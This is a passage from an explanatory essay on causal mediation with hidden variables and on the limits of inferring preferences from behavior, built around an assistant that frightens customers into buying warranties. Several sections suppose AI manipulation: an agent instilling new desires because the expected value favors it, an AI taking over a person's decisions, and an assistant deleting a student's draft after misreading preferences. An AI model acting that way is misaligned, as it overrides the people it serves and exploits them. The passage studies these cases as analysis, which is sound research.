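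A survey can offer more categories by asking for a number between 0 and 100. But having enough categories doesn't guarantee completeness, and researchers generally can't verify completeness from data. Guo and colleagues cite a result that explains why. If Z has a larger dimension than the hidden variable, any distribution that violates completeness is arbitrarily close to one that satisfies it. The warranty decision may also depend on beliefs about the cost of repairs, the length of the warranty and the honesty of the shop, and the proxies would then have to track all of them.

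Even when the equations have a unique solution, it may be unstable. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) separates four questions about a bridge function: whether it exists, whether it is unique, whether it has a causal meaning and whether it can be estimated stably. In the example, a one-point error in the purchase rate of the Z = 1 group moves the estimated effect through inference from 20 points to about 21. If Z were instead a weak question that 55% of persuaded customers and 45% of the others answer with yes, the same error would move the estimate from 20 to 25.

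Ghassami and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data that met all their conditions. With 8,000 simulated people and a single hidden mediator, the 95% confidence intervals averaged 0.19 in width. The average width was 1.37 when the mediator and both proxies had two dimensions and there were five background variables.

Guo and colleagues also describe a method that recovers the size, pass rate and purchase rate of each hidden group. It requires the two proxies and the purchase to be independent of one another within each group. The method does not identify which group is which. A researcher can label the groups by assuming that persuaded people pass more often, but frightened people might pass more often instead.

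### Could a survey or a conversation log qualify?

The first proxy, W, may be related to buying in its own right, but the message may affect it only by changing belief. The second proxy, Z, may respond to the message directly, but it may be related to buying only through belief. W and Z must also be unrelated to each other given belief.

A survey question that could serve as W is hard to write because people often learn what to say from the message itself. Suppose the story mentions the very figure that the quiz asks about. Some customers can repeat the figure without believing it, so unpersuaded customers now pass 40% of the time after the story, but still 30% after the plain statement. If nothing else in the example changes, the two-proxy method attributes 30 points to inference when the true number is 20, because it treats the extra correct answers as a sign of changed beliefs when they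 came from memory. A question about something the story doesn't mention would be safer, but it might also be a weaker measure of the relevant belief.

Z could be a question whose answers the story does influence, as long as the customer's mood doesn't affect both the answer and the purchase. The shop would have to ask it before the customer decides, since people who have just bought a warranty may exaggerate the risk to justify the expense. But asking about breakdowns then may worry people. The shop could survey some customers and record the purchases of others, but then it wouldn't know that 38% both pass and buy, which the original calculation requires. *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) shows how to combine two such samples using instrumental variables, which here would be things that affect purchases only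 by influencing belief. The shop must still measure the mediator itself in the surveyed sample.

Two answers in one survey are also likely to share causes besides belief. A careful reader may do well on both questions, and someone who wants to please the assistant may agree with both.

A conversation log offers far more material than a survey. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) used language models to extract proxies for a hidden medical condition from hospital notes. The condition was a common cause of treatment and outcome, not a mediator, but similar independence requirements apply. The paper proved that two proxies taken from the same piece of text violate those requirements. In a fully synthetic test where the true effect was 1.3, one version of the method estimated 1.304 when the proxies came from two separate texts and 1.430 when they came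 from a single text.

Separate texts are not always enough. Chen and colleagues found that some patients' nursing and radiology notes both reflected lung cancer, which the researchers were neither studying nor measuring. In a sales chat, a customer's fear could similarly affect every line they write.

The shop cannot use two of the safeguards in this work. Chen and colleagues recommend using only text written before the treatment, but a belief caused by the story can show up only in text written after it. They also assume that the text itself influences nothing, but in a chat the assistant reads what the customer writes and adapts its next message, so the customer's words can affect the purchase.

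To flag proxies that may be unsuitable, Chen and colleagues calculate the odds ratio between the two, which is 1 if they are unrelated. They reject proxies that are barely related, since at least one probably carries little information about the hidden variable, and proxies related more strongly than the hidden variable could plausibly explain. Their experiments used an upper limit of 2, and the settings that passed had low bias. But the right limit depends on the case. The two valid questions in the warranty example have an odds ratio of 3.5, so a limit of 2 would reject them, and two questions that both tracked fear could have the same ratio.

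### Bounds when the proxies fall short

A shop with one uncalibrated quiz can still try to calculate a range. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds for hidden mediators that need only one proxy and do not rely on completeness or known error rates. The bounds still require that there are no hidden common causes and that the message affects the proxy only through the mediator. They also require that a bridge function exists and is never negative.

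To apply the bounds, the shop divides the frequency of each quiz result after the plain statement by its frequency after the story. This gives 0.30/0.55 = 0.55 for passing and 0.70/0.45 = 1.56 for failing. Multiplying the 60% who bought after the story by these ratios gives bounds of 33% and 93% for the mixed case. The effect through inference is therefore between −33 and +27 points.

That range is too wide for the shop to know whether changing beliefs raised or lowered sales. It will include zero whatever the data are, because the ratios average to 1 across customers who heard the story, so the smallest is never above 1 and the largest is never below it. If the story barely changes the quiz answers, the shop can conclude from the bounds that the effect through inference is small, but it can never conclude from them that there is any effect. A more accurate quiz can even make the bounds wider.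 If persuaded customers always passed and the others never did, the range would run from −40 to +60.

This is because the formula ignores the 38% of customers who both pass and buy. The shop can improve on it by using that figure, if it accepts the other assumptions of the original quiz calculation. As the table shows, inference then accounts for at least 11 points, even if the shop knows nothing about how often persuaded customers pass. If the shop also assumes that fear never lowers sales, inference accounts for 11 to 40 points.

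### Hidden common causes and hidden recanting witnesses

Several recent methods relax the assumption of no hidden common causes by finding proxies for those causes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) handles hidden causes that the treatment itself brings about, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) handles those that occur alongside an observed recanting witness. In *Mediation analysis with unmeasured confounding between parallel mediators and outcome*, Shuai, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the mediators themselves as proxies, but their linear model requires each hidden cause to affect at least three of them. All three methods require data on the mediators, which the shop can't see.

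Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, come closer to the shop's problem. They consider a treatment that affects a hidden witness and a later, observed mediator, where the witness influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the warranty example, fear would be the witness and belief the mediator. They identify the effect the strict designer wants, with fear at its baseline value everywhere. Their method does not help the less strict designer, whose effect is not identifiable even when fear is perfectly measured.

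The method needs two proxies for fear that satisfy completeness. Given fear, neither proxy may be related to belief, and the message must affect one of them only through fear. The method also needs the usual cross-world assumption. If these conditions hold, it can perform much better than analyses that treat one or both proxies as the hidden variable. In data sets of 1,000 people simulated by Wu and colleagues, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 21% to 34% for those analyses.

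Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an American survey that followed people from high school to 2013. The treatment was a college-preparatory track, the observed mediator was a test of cognitive ability, and the outcome was hourly wages. The hidden variable was a set of traits such as self-discipline. One group of proxies for these traits was lateness, absence and time spent on homework, and the other was suspensions, fights and arrests. They had to assume that none of these proxies directly affects test scores, which is doubtful for homework.

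The path through cognitive ability raised wages by $3.18 an hour when the other influences were at levels typical of the college track, but lowered wages by $3.47 an hour when they were at levels typical of the general track. Wu and colleagues suggest that high ability may raise wages only when self-discipline and similar traits accompany it. Under a path-specific objective, a reversal like this would mean that the choice of baseline action determines whether the agent gains or loses by using a permitted path.

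Everyone in that survey had taken the cognitive test, but the shop has no direct measure of belief either. Wu and colleagues leave to future research the case where both the witness and the later mediator are hidden.

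## Proofs that different minds can produce the same behavior

Even if the shop could predict perfectly what every customer would do after any message the assistant might send, it still couldn't work out what the customers want. Other proofs and models show that even complete knowledge of behavior may not be enough to determine what form a thought takes, or whether evidence or desire produced a belief.

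### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how much an observer can infer about what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a *compatible* pair (p, R), one for which p(R) = π.

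Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, so that p(R) = π for every R. A complete description of someone's behavior therefore rules out no reward function.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preferences also stays the same. Two different goals can also call for the same actions in one environment, but an observer can separate them by watching a rational person in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even when the observer watches the person in more environments, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is. Whatever an AI then does on the person's behalf, under some reward function it falls short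 of the best result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The planner in that proof is absurd, and a scientist would normally reject it for a simpler or more natural explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether Occam's razor would remove the problem. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

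Three odd pairs fit any policy. Take a customer who buys the warranty after the alarming story and declines it after the plain statement:

- The *indifferent* planner comes with a reward of zero for everything. This customer wants nothing and buys by reflex.
- The *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the customer actually does and 0 for anything else. This customer never makes a mistake.
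- The *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the customer actually does and 0 for anything else. This customer always does what they like least.

All three odd pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program for any compatible pair, however sensible, can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs. So if the shortest program for a compatible pair has length K, each odd pair has a program no longer than K + c, where c is the length of the extra lines.

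A similar construction reverses the sign of the reward in any explanation. For a pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R) and is about equally complex. So we can't use simplicity to tell a customer who wants to avoid a ruined kitchen from one who wants a ruined kitchen and plans exactly backwards.

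The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. It holds in any language that can express the extra steps briefly, as ordinary ones can. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make the razor favor the true pair, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. A rule that the planner and the reward must be similarly complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it could still allow a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

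Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, given a suitable language. They also conjecture that any *reasonable* pair, one that matches human judgments about what the person wants and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. Their arguments for this are qualitative. A reasonable pair has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and can change within one person, so the policy alone doesn't determine them.

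Whether or not the conjecture is true, the observer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error. A preference for simplicity favors the odd pairs if the conjecture is true, and if it is false, gives no grounds for choosing the reasonable pair, which is then about as simple as the odd ones. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

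### Overridden or merely changed

The alarming story may have made customers act against what they want, or it may have changed what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann address this question in an appendix. They add a switch to the person's world, which an AI agent sets at the start. When the switch is off, the person follows their ordinary policy, which perfectly serves their original reward. When it is on, the person follows a policy that perfectly serves a different reward, which the agent has chosen. Manipulative advertising is a mild example of turning the switch on, and coercive brain surgery is an extreme one.

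The observer knows how the person behaves in both positions and considers two planners and two rewards, which make four combinations:

| | Same reward in both positions | Reward changes with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Rational in both positions | Wrongly predicts the same behavior in both | The person rationally pursues a changed reward |
| Rational only with the switch off | The agent has overridden the person | The agent has overridden the person, but the new behavior happens to suit the changed reward |

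Behavior rules out only the top-left combination. The other three predict the same behavior, including what the person does under the agent's influence.

An observer who assumes a particular reward can calculate *regret*, which is how much worse the person does by that reward than if the agent had acted differently. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the agent overrides a reward when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret. If customers want only to save money and the story makes them overpay, the regret is high. If the story gave them a real desire for a warranty and they satisfied it, the regret by that new reward is zero.

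This definition has no natural default, as its authors point out, so an agent that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. A path-specific objective avoids this because the designer names a baseline action, but the designer then has to defend that choice.

The ambiguity can also give an agent a reason to override people. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10 by their original reward, while instilling a new, easily satisfied desire is worth 500 by the new reward but 6 by the original. If the agent assigns just a 1% probability to the new desire being genuine, the expected value of instilling it is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94, which is more than 10. If the person isn't fully rational, the agent can gain even without that 1%, by taking over the person's decisions and pursuing their original reward more effectively than they would.

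### Alice's poker hand

An observer who could look inside the process might learn more. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the pot, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

Alice may want to win money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and for this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she probably judged from the cards that Bob was unlikely to beat her. If she wants to seduce him, she probably judged from his confidence that he would win.

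Alice's algorithm could reveal how she decides whether to call. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while another estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who read the program would know which version was playing, provided the variable labeled as her chance of winning really stood for that. A human brain has no such labels, so an observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

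The two algorithms agree on this hand, but they are different policies. The first ignores Bob's manner and the second ignores the cards. An experiment can tell them apart because if Bob looked nervous and the cards stayed the same, the Alice who wants money would still call, while the Alice who wants Bob would fold. No experiment on her moves can rule out a third Alice, who wants to lose but misreads the cards so consistently that she always plays like the first. Behavior can therefore show which information Alice uses, but not whether she wants to win. The shop question about inference and affect is more like asking which information she uses.

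### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine objects in a picture-like format or as sets of abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavior couldn't settle the question, because any theory of a representation has to be tested together with a theory of the processes that use it.

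Anderson divides these processes into three kinds. Encoding turns a stimulus into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal state into a response. Suppose a rival theory has different internal states, and a function f translates each state of the first theory into a different state of the rival. If the first theory encodes a stimulus as x, the rival encodes it as f(x). The rival also needs a process T\* that turns f(x) into f(y) whenever T turns x into y. Such a process always exists, because T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ translates the rival's state back, applies T and translates the result forward again. The rival decodes with D\* = D∘f⁻¹, which translates its state back and applies D. Both theories then predict the same response to every stimulus.

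Anderson's example is an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, they rotate a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, they store a list of lines and angles and adjust the numbers for its tilt in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a more tilted letter.

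Mimicry is more relevant to mediators than the theorem about rewards is. In the model where belief and fear both raise the chance of a purchase, a theorist could replace "the customer is frightened" with "the customer vaguely believes that something bad will happen". If the arrows and numbers stay the same, the model still predicts the same purchases, but the theorist would now count the route that went through fear as inference.

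Response times limit this freedom, because a rival theory that translates back and forth at every step will predict slower responses unless it can do the extra work quickly enough. Anderson assumes that it can, but concedes that better knowledge of physiology could rule this out. He adds that a simpler process usually exists anyway, as in the letter example. He thinks parsimony and efficiency might also favor one theory, but doubts that they could show whether a representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data. Brain studies of the time did not settle the question. They suggested that the right hemisphere handles spatial tasks better and the left handles verbal tasks better, but both hemispheres might store information in the same format and run different procedures on it.

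Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. One of the fallacies he lists is the claim that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection matters for belief and fear because fear can also come with a faster pulse and narrowed attention, and it may fade when a person calms down even if the evidence hasn't changed. A "vague belief" that imitated fear perfectly would need all of these features, and it would then be fear. Anderson accepts that the distinction between two theories becomes almost meaningless once their operations match step for step. A real dispute about routes must therefore involve a difference that a measurement or an intervention could detect.

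### Motivated reasoners who look Bayesian

Political scientists face a version of the problem that bears even more directly on inference and affect. A *Bayesian* reasoner starts with a prior belief and adjusts it according to how likely the new evidence would be if each possibility were true. A *motivated* reasoner also leans toward conclusions they would like to reach.

Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives a formula for motivated beliefs. If q is the objective probability of a possibility and v measures how much the person likes believing in it, the motivated belief is proportional to q × eᵛ. A Bayesian belief is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Little points out that eᵛ has the same place in the motivated formula as the likelihood has in the Bayesian one.

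A customer who has just paid for a washing machine thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break down (odds of 1 to 4). A shop assistant then shows them figures that, taken at face value, are four times as likely if the machine will break down as if it won't. A Bayesian who trusted the figures would move to even odds, or 50%. This customer moves only to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. They may distrust the shop and treat the figures as half as strong, or they may accept the figures in full and then halve the odds because they want to have made a good purchase.

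The formula also works if v stands for the pull of fear. If a story doubles the odds as evidence and the fear it causes doubles them again, the customer's belief that the machine will break down rises from 20% to 50%. The belief of a calm customer would rise by the same amount if they thought the story was four times as likely with a machine that was going to break down as with one that wasn't. Even a quiz that measured belief without error would record only the combined change, so the strict designer would have to measure fear as well.

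Different reasoning processes can produce the same response to evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the motivated reasoning observational equivalence problem. They describe a climate skeptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article about a "climate hoax". The skeptic may be protecting a belief, in which case persuasion requires changing or satisfying that motive. Or the skeptic may be trying to reach the truth but trusting the wrong source, in which case persuasion requires evidence from a source they trust.

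Giving everyone the same message doesn't remove the ambiguity. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a statement of the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have trusted climate scientists less. Even people who move away from a message may be reasoning accurately. It can make sense to conclude the opposite of what a well-informed speaker recommends if the listener thinks the speaker has opposing interests and is addressing a different audience. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) likewise shows that two rational people with opposing beliefs can sometimes each become more confident in their own belief after seeing the same data.

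None of this shows that people are Bayesian. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, describe much of the classic evidence as "symmetrically undiagnostic" because it neither supports nor undermines the view that people reason approximately as Bayesians. An analyst who can choose any prior and any likelihood can fit almost any data. They suggest measuring how confident people are in their beliefs as well as what they believe, which would give the analyst less freedom in choosing priors and likelihoods.

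Asking customers how far they trust the shop may not reveal which process was at work, because a motive can distort trust too. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models a reader who likes a politician and sees a critical article about her. The reader wants to keep both a good opinion of the politician and a coherent view of the world, so they conclude that the newspaper is biased. They have no wish to think badly of the newspaper, but doing so makes the belief they care about easier to hold. If a customer who has just bought a machine says the figures are unreliable, that distrust may explain their belief about the machine, or it may come from their wish to hold that belief.

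### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence depends on the analyst's freedom to decide how a person interpreted the evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites a theorem by Shmaya and Yariv that if some messages raise a customer's belief and others lower it, there is always some interpretation of the messages under which the customer is a perfect Bayesian.

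Noor and Yang restrict the freedom by asking what a person would believe if they departed from the standard model only in not fully trusting the source. They compare a request for money from a relative with one from an acquaintance. The relative asks with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, and the acquaintance with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise. A request doubles the odds of need in both cases, so a fully trusting Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from each.

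Now suppose the recipient thinks there is a 1% chance that the message comes from a scammer who always asks. If the odds of need were even beforehand, the relative's request raises the probability of need to 66%, but the acquaintance's raises it only to 50.2%, because the acquaintance asks so rarely that a scam is the more likely explanation. This kind of distrust makes beliefs depend on how rare a message is. In Little's formula, a fixed wish multiplies the odds by the same amount for rare and common messages. An experimenter who could vary how often a message occurs, and tell people how often, could in principle distinguish distrust from a wish.

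Another way to test whether someone is a Bayesian or a motivated reasoner is to vary the order in which they receive information. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief but may affect a motivated reasoner's, because a motivated reasoner can process facts differently after learning which conclusion to want. In one of their experiments, people learned which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition either before or after reading other information about it. The order made no detectable difference to the effect of the endorsement.

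In their other experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those told to argue in favor said they would vote yes about 7% more often than those told to argue the opposite. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. Order can affect memory for other reasons, so the result isn't conclusive, but it counts against a purely Bayesian account. Other researchers, including Thaler, use artificial signals for which the correct response is known.

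### What follows for inference and affect

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves the reward undetermined, but a reward is not a mediator. In the model where belief and fear act separately, the story's effect was 0.20 through inference and 0.15 through affect. This split stays the same whether an observer says the customers want nothing, want to do exactly what they do, or want the opposite. If the shop can identify the routes from measurements and assumptions, it doesn't need to know what the customers want.

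Knowing what a customer wants would not reveal which cognitive process led to the purchase either, since a customer who wants to avoid expensive repairs could buy the warranty through inference or out of fear. The proofs that limit the study of mediators are those about recanting witnesses and hidden variables.

Calling a route a bias requires a normative assumption. Suppose the warranty costs $100 and saves the customer $60 in repairs on average, and a frightened customer buys it and gains peace of mind that they value at $50. The customer has lost $40 by acting on fear if the observer counts only money, but has gained $10 by acting sensibly on that fear if peace of mind counts too. The route is affect in both cases, and measuring fear won't show which description is right. An observer can fit a model that treats a particular bias as an error, but the normative assumption then comes from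 the model.

A designer can exclude fear from a path-specific objective without calling fear a bias. They may simply not want an assistant to profit from frightening people, even people who would be right to act on their fear. That judgment is about what the machine may do and doesn't require a theory of what each customer really wants.

### Whether the distinction names a fact about the mind

There may be no fact about the mind for the shop to discover. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people distinguish counsel from manipulation by asking whose free will caused an action. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will. But this treats the will as uncaused, when desires always have causes, including biology and circumstances. The better an AI can predict a person,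 the less sense the distinction makes. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers a possible reply based on his own comparison with everyday ideas about physics, which are wrong in places, though many correspond roughly to rigorous concepts. Temperature is useful because nobody can track every particle, and agency might similarly be useful to observers who can't predict every action. But he finds that this doesn't support the distinction he needs, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly and would still count as an agent in this sense.

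His objection is strong against the moral distinction but weaker against the causal one. Inference and affect can both result from an unbroken chain of earlier causes, but they differ in how the customer would respond to different changes. A purchase based on the assistant's failure figures should become less likely if the assistant admits that the figures were wrong. If the purchase was based on fear, it should become less likely when the customer calms down, even with the figures uncorrected. A perfectly predictable customer would still show this difference, and an AI that predicted people better would detect it more easily.

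This reply assumes that "fear" is a single variable. A shop could test that by reducing fear in two ways, such as a breathing exercise and cheerful music. If both reduced fear equally and neither affected anything else relevant, they should reduce purchases equally. If one reduced purchases much more, "fear" would probably be a label for several states, and the designer would have to say which of them to exclude.

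## Fitting models of biased people to their choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any preference can explain a person's choices if it is paired with a suitable way of planning. In practice, researchers who infer what people want consider only a few ways of planning. They write each candidate process as a program and work out what a person following it would do under different beliefs and preferences. They then calculate which combination of process, beliefs and preferences makes the observed choices most probable. The method needs only a record of choices, without a quiz or heart monitor. But researchers make the normative assumption when they list the candidates, and they can use the data only to compare explanations on that list.

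### Two walks to lunch

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behavior. Early methods usually assumed that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Under that assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit must prefer smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added two systematic errors to the model: false beliefs and a form of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*.

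A hyperbolic discounter treats a reward worth u that is d steps away as if it were worth u/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* planner does and tries to avoid the temptation.

In the main example, two people walk through a small town to find lunch. The town has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2. Alice takes the shortest route to the Cafe, which passes D2, and ends up eating at D2. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the Cafe.

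Invented distances show how much we can learn from these walks. D1 is 4 steps from the start and D2 is 5. The Cafe is 7 steps away by the short route and 8 by the long one. The Cafe is worth 10, a donut is worth u at either branch, and k is 1. At the start, the Cafe counts as 10/8 = 1.25 and a donut at D1 as u/5, so Alice heads for the Cafe only if u is below 6.25. When she is one step from D2, the Cafe is 3 steps away and counts as 10/4 = 2.5, while the donut counts as u/2, so she gives in only if u is above 5.

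If Alice is a naive planner with these traits, a donut is therefore worth between 5 and 6.25 to her, and she likes the Cafe better even though she ate at D2. For Beth, the range is 5 to 5.56. If a donut were worth less than 5 to her, she could walk past D2 without giving in and would take the short route, and if it were worth more than 5.56, she would go straight to D1.

But temptation isn't the only possible explanation for either walk:

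| Walk | Temptation | False or missing belief | Plain preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the Cafe, then into D2 | Gave in on the way | Didn't know D1 was open | Likes D2 better than D1 |
| The long way to the Cafe | Avoided passing D2 | Thought the Noodle Shop was open | Enjoys a long walk |

Alice's walk rules out the possibility that she wanted a donut above all, liked both branches equally and knew about both, because she would then have gone to D1. Telling the remaining explanations apart requires more information. An observer could tell Alice that D1 is open and watch her next walk. If she went to D2 again, ignorance would no longer explain her choice.

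Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible walkers, each with its own utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planning. It multiplies the prior probability of each walker by the probability that such a walker would take the observed route. This gives a probability for every combination, so the program can report that several explanations remain plausible.

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues showed similar walks to human judges. They told 120 judges that the walker knew all the relevant facts, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the Cafe. These judges found temptation the most plausible explanation, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. Another 71 judges wrote their own explanations without this information. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation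 lower.

In a third comparison, 50 judges saw one person eat donuts twice and take the long way to the Cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the Cafe, and 54% of the judges thought so. A program without hyperbolic discounting would infer a preference for donuts and treat the trip to the Cafe as noise. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' figure ran from 47% to 61%, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the Cafe, but it suggests that they don't just count choices.

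Agreement with human judges also isn't evidence that the explanation is true. The walkers were fictional, and the judges may share the program's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues said that finding a different standard of comparison was a priority for later work.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A list of biases can easily omit the one that caused the behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting as a bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

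Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and predicts what a person would do. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows what the person wanted in some of the mazes.

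Shah and colleagues tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated walker, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and planners who misjudged the risk of slipping. The mazes were 14 squares by 14, with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. For each method, they inferred the rewards, planned the best route for those rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that route earned.

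| Method, using the neural network | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the walker is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias from 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the bias recovered 7 to 10 percentage points more of the possible reward than the better fixed assumption did, but Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network lost more than this. For an optimal walker, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Averaged over all 12 walkers, however, the exact program recovered 71.9%, less than both successful ways of learning the bias. It recovered only 8.7% when the walker was optimal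 apart from noise.

Their results also give a reason not to judge a model of a person by how well it predicts behavior. The network that learned without help predicted walkers' moves in new mazes better than any other method. It predicted 72.4% of an optimal walker's moves but recovered almost none of the reward. The network that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6%, and the exact program only 25.7%. Several moves are often equally good, so exact prediction is hard even for someone who knows the goal. The same caution applies to the much larger neural models of human choice that researchers have trained since.

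### How a wrong model corrupts the result

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Later theoretical work asks how close to the truth a model of behavior has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behavior, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the exact conditions under which an error leads to false conclusions about the reward. It covers three common models, in which people choose optimally, usually choose better options but make random errors, or, in a variant, trade reward against keeping their behavior as random as possible.

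Some errors are harmless if the observer only needs to rank the options. In the second model, the odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 are e^(β(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the options' rewards and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. An observer who assumes twice the true β will infer reward differences half the true size, but will still rank the options correctly.

Other errors reverse the ranking. Suppose a customer would buy the warranty 49% of the time if only their preferences and random noise mattered, but a slight tendency to click the right-hand button raises this to 51%. An observer who doesn't know about the tendency concludes that the customer prefers to buy, and an assistant that maximizes the inferred reward will sell them the warranty every time. The harm may be substantial, because a nearly even split can come from a strong preference combined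 with very noisy choices.

Skalse and Abate began this line of work with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they extended it by measuring how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and found that mild errors in the model of behavior can cause large errors in the reward. Among the earlier studies they review, an experimental study by Chan and colleagues also found large errors, but these shrank as the models became more accurate. Another, by Freedman and colleagues, found that a mistake about which options a person thought they had is catastrophic in some cases. A shop could make this mistake if some of its customers didn't realize they could decline the warranty.

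Later research covers less idealized people. In 2025, Skalse and Abate extended their analysis of ambiguity to people who don't discount exponentially, including hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both an agent's world model and its reward as uncertain, and examines what the agent might do in new situations given that uncertainty.

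In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They model such a person either as having *no regret*, which roughly means that over time they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have, or as gradually approaching noisy optimality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the person's reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Similarly, the early choices of customers who are learning about appliance failures from an assistant may be a poor guide to what they want.

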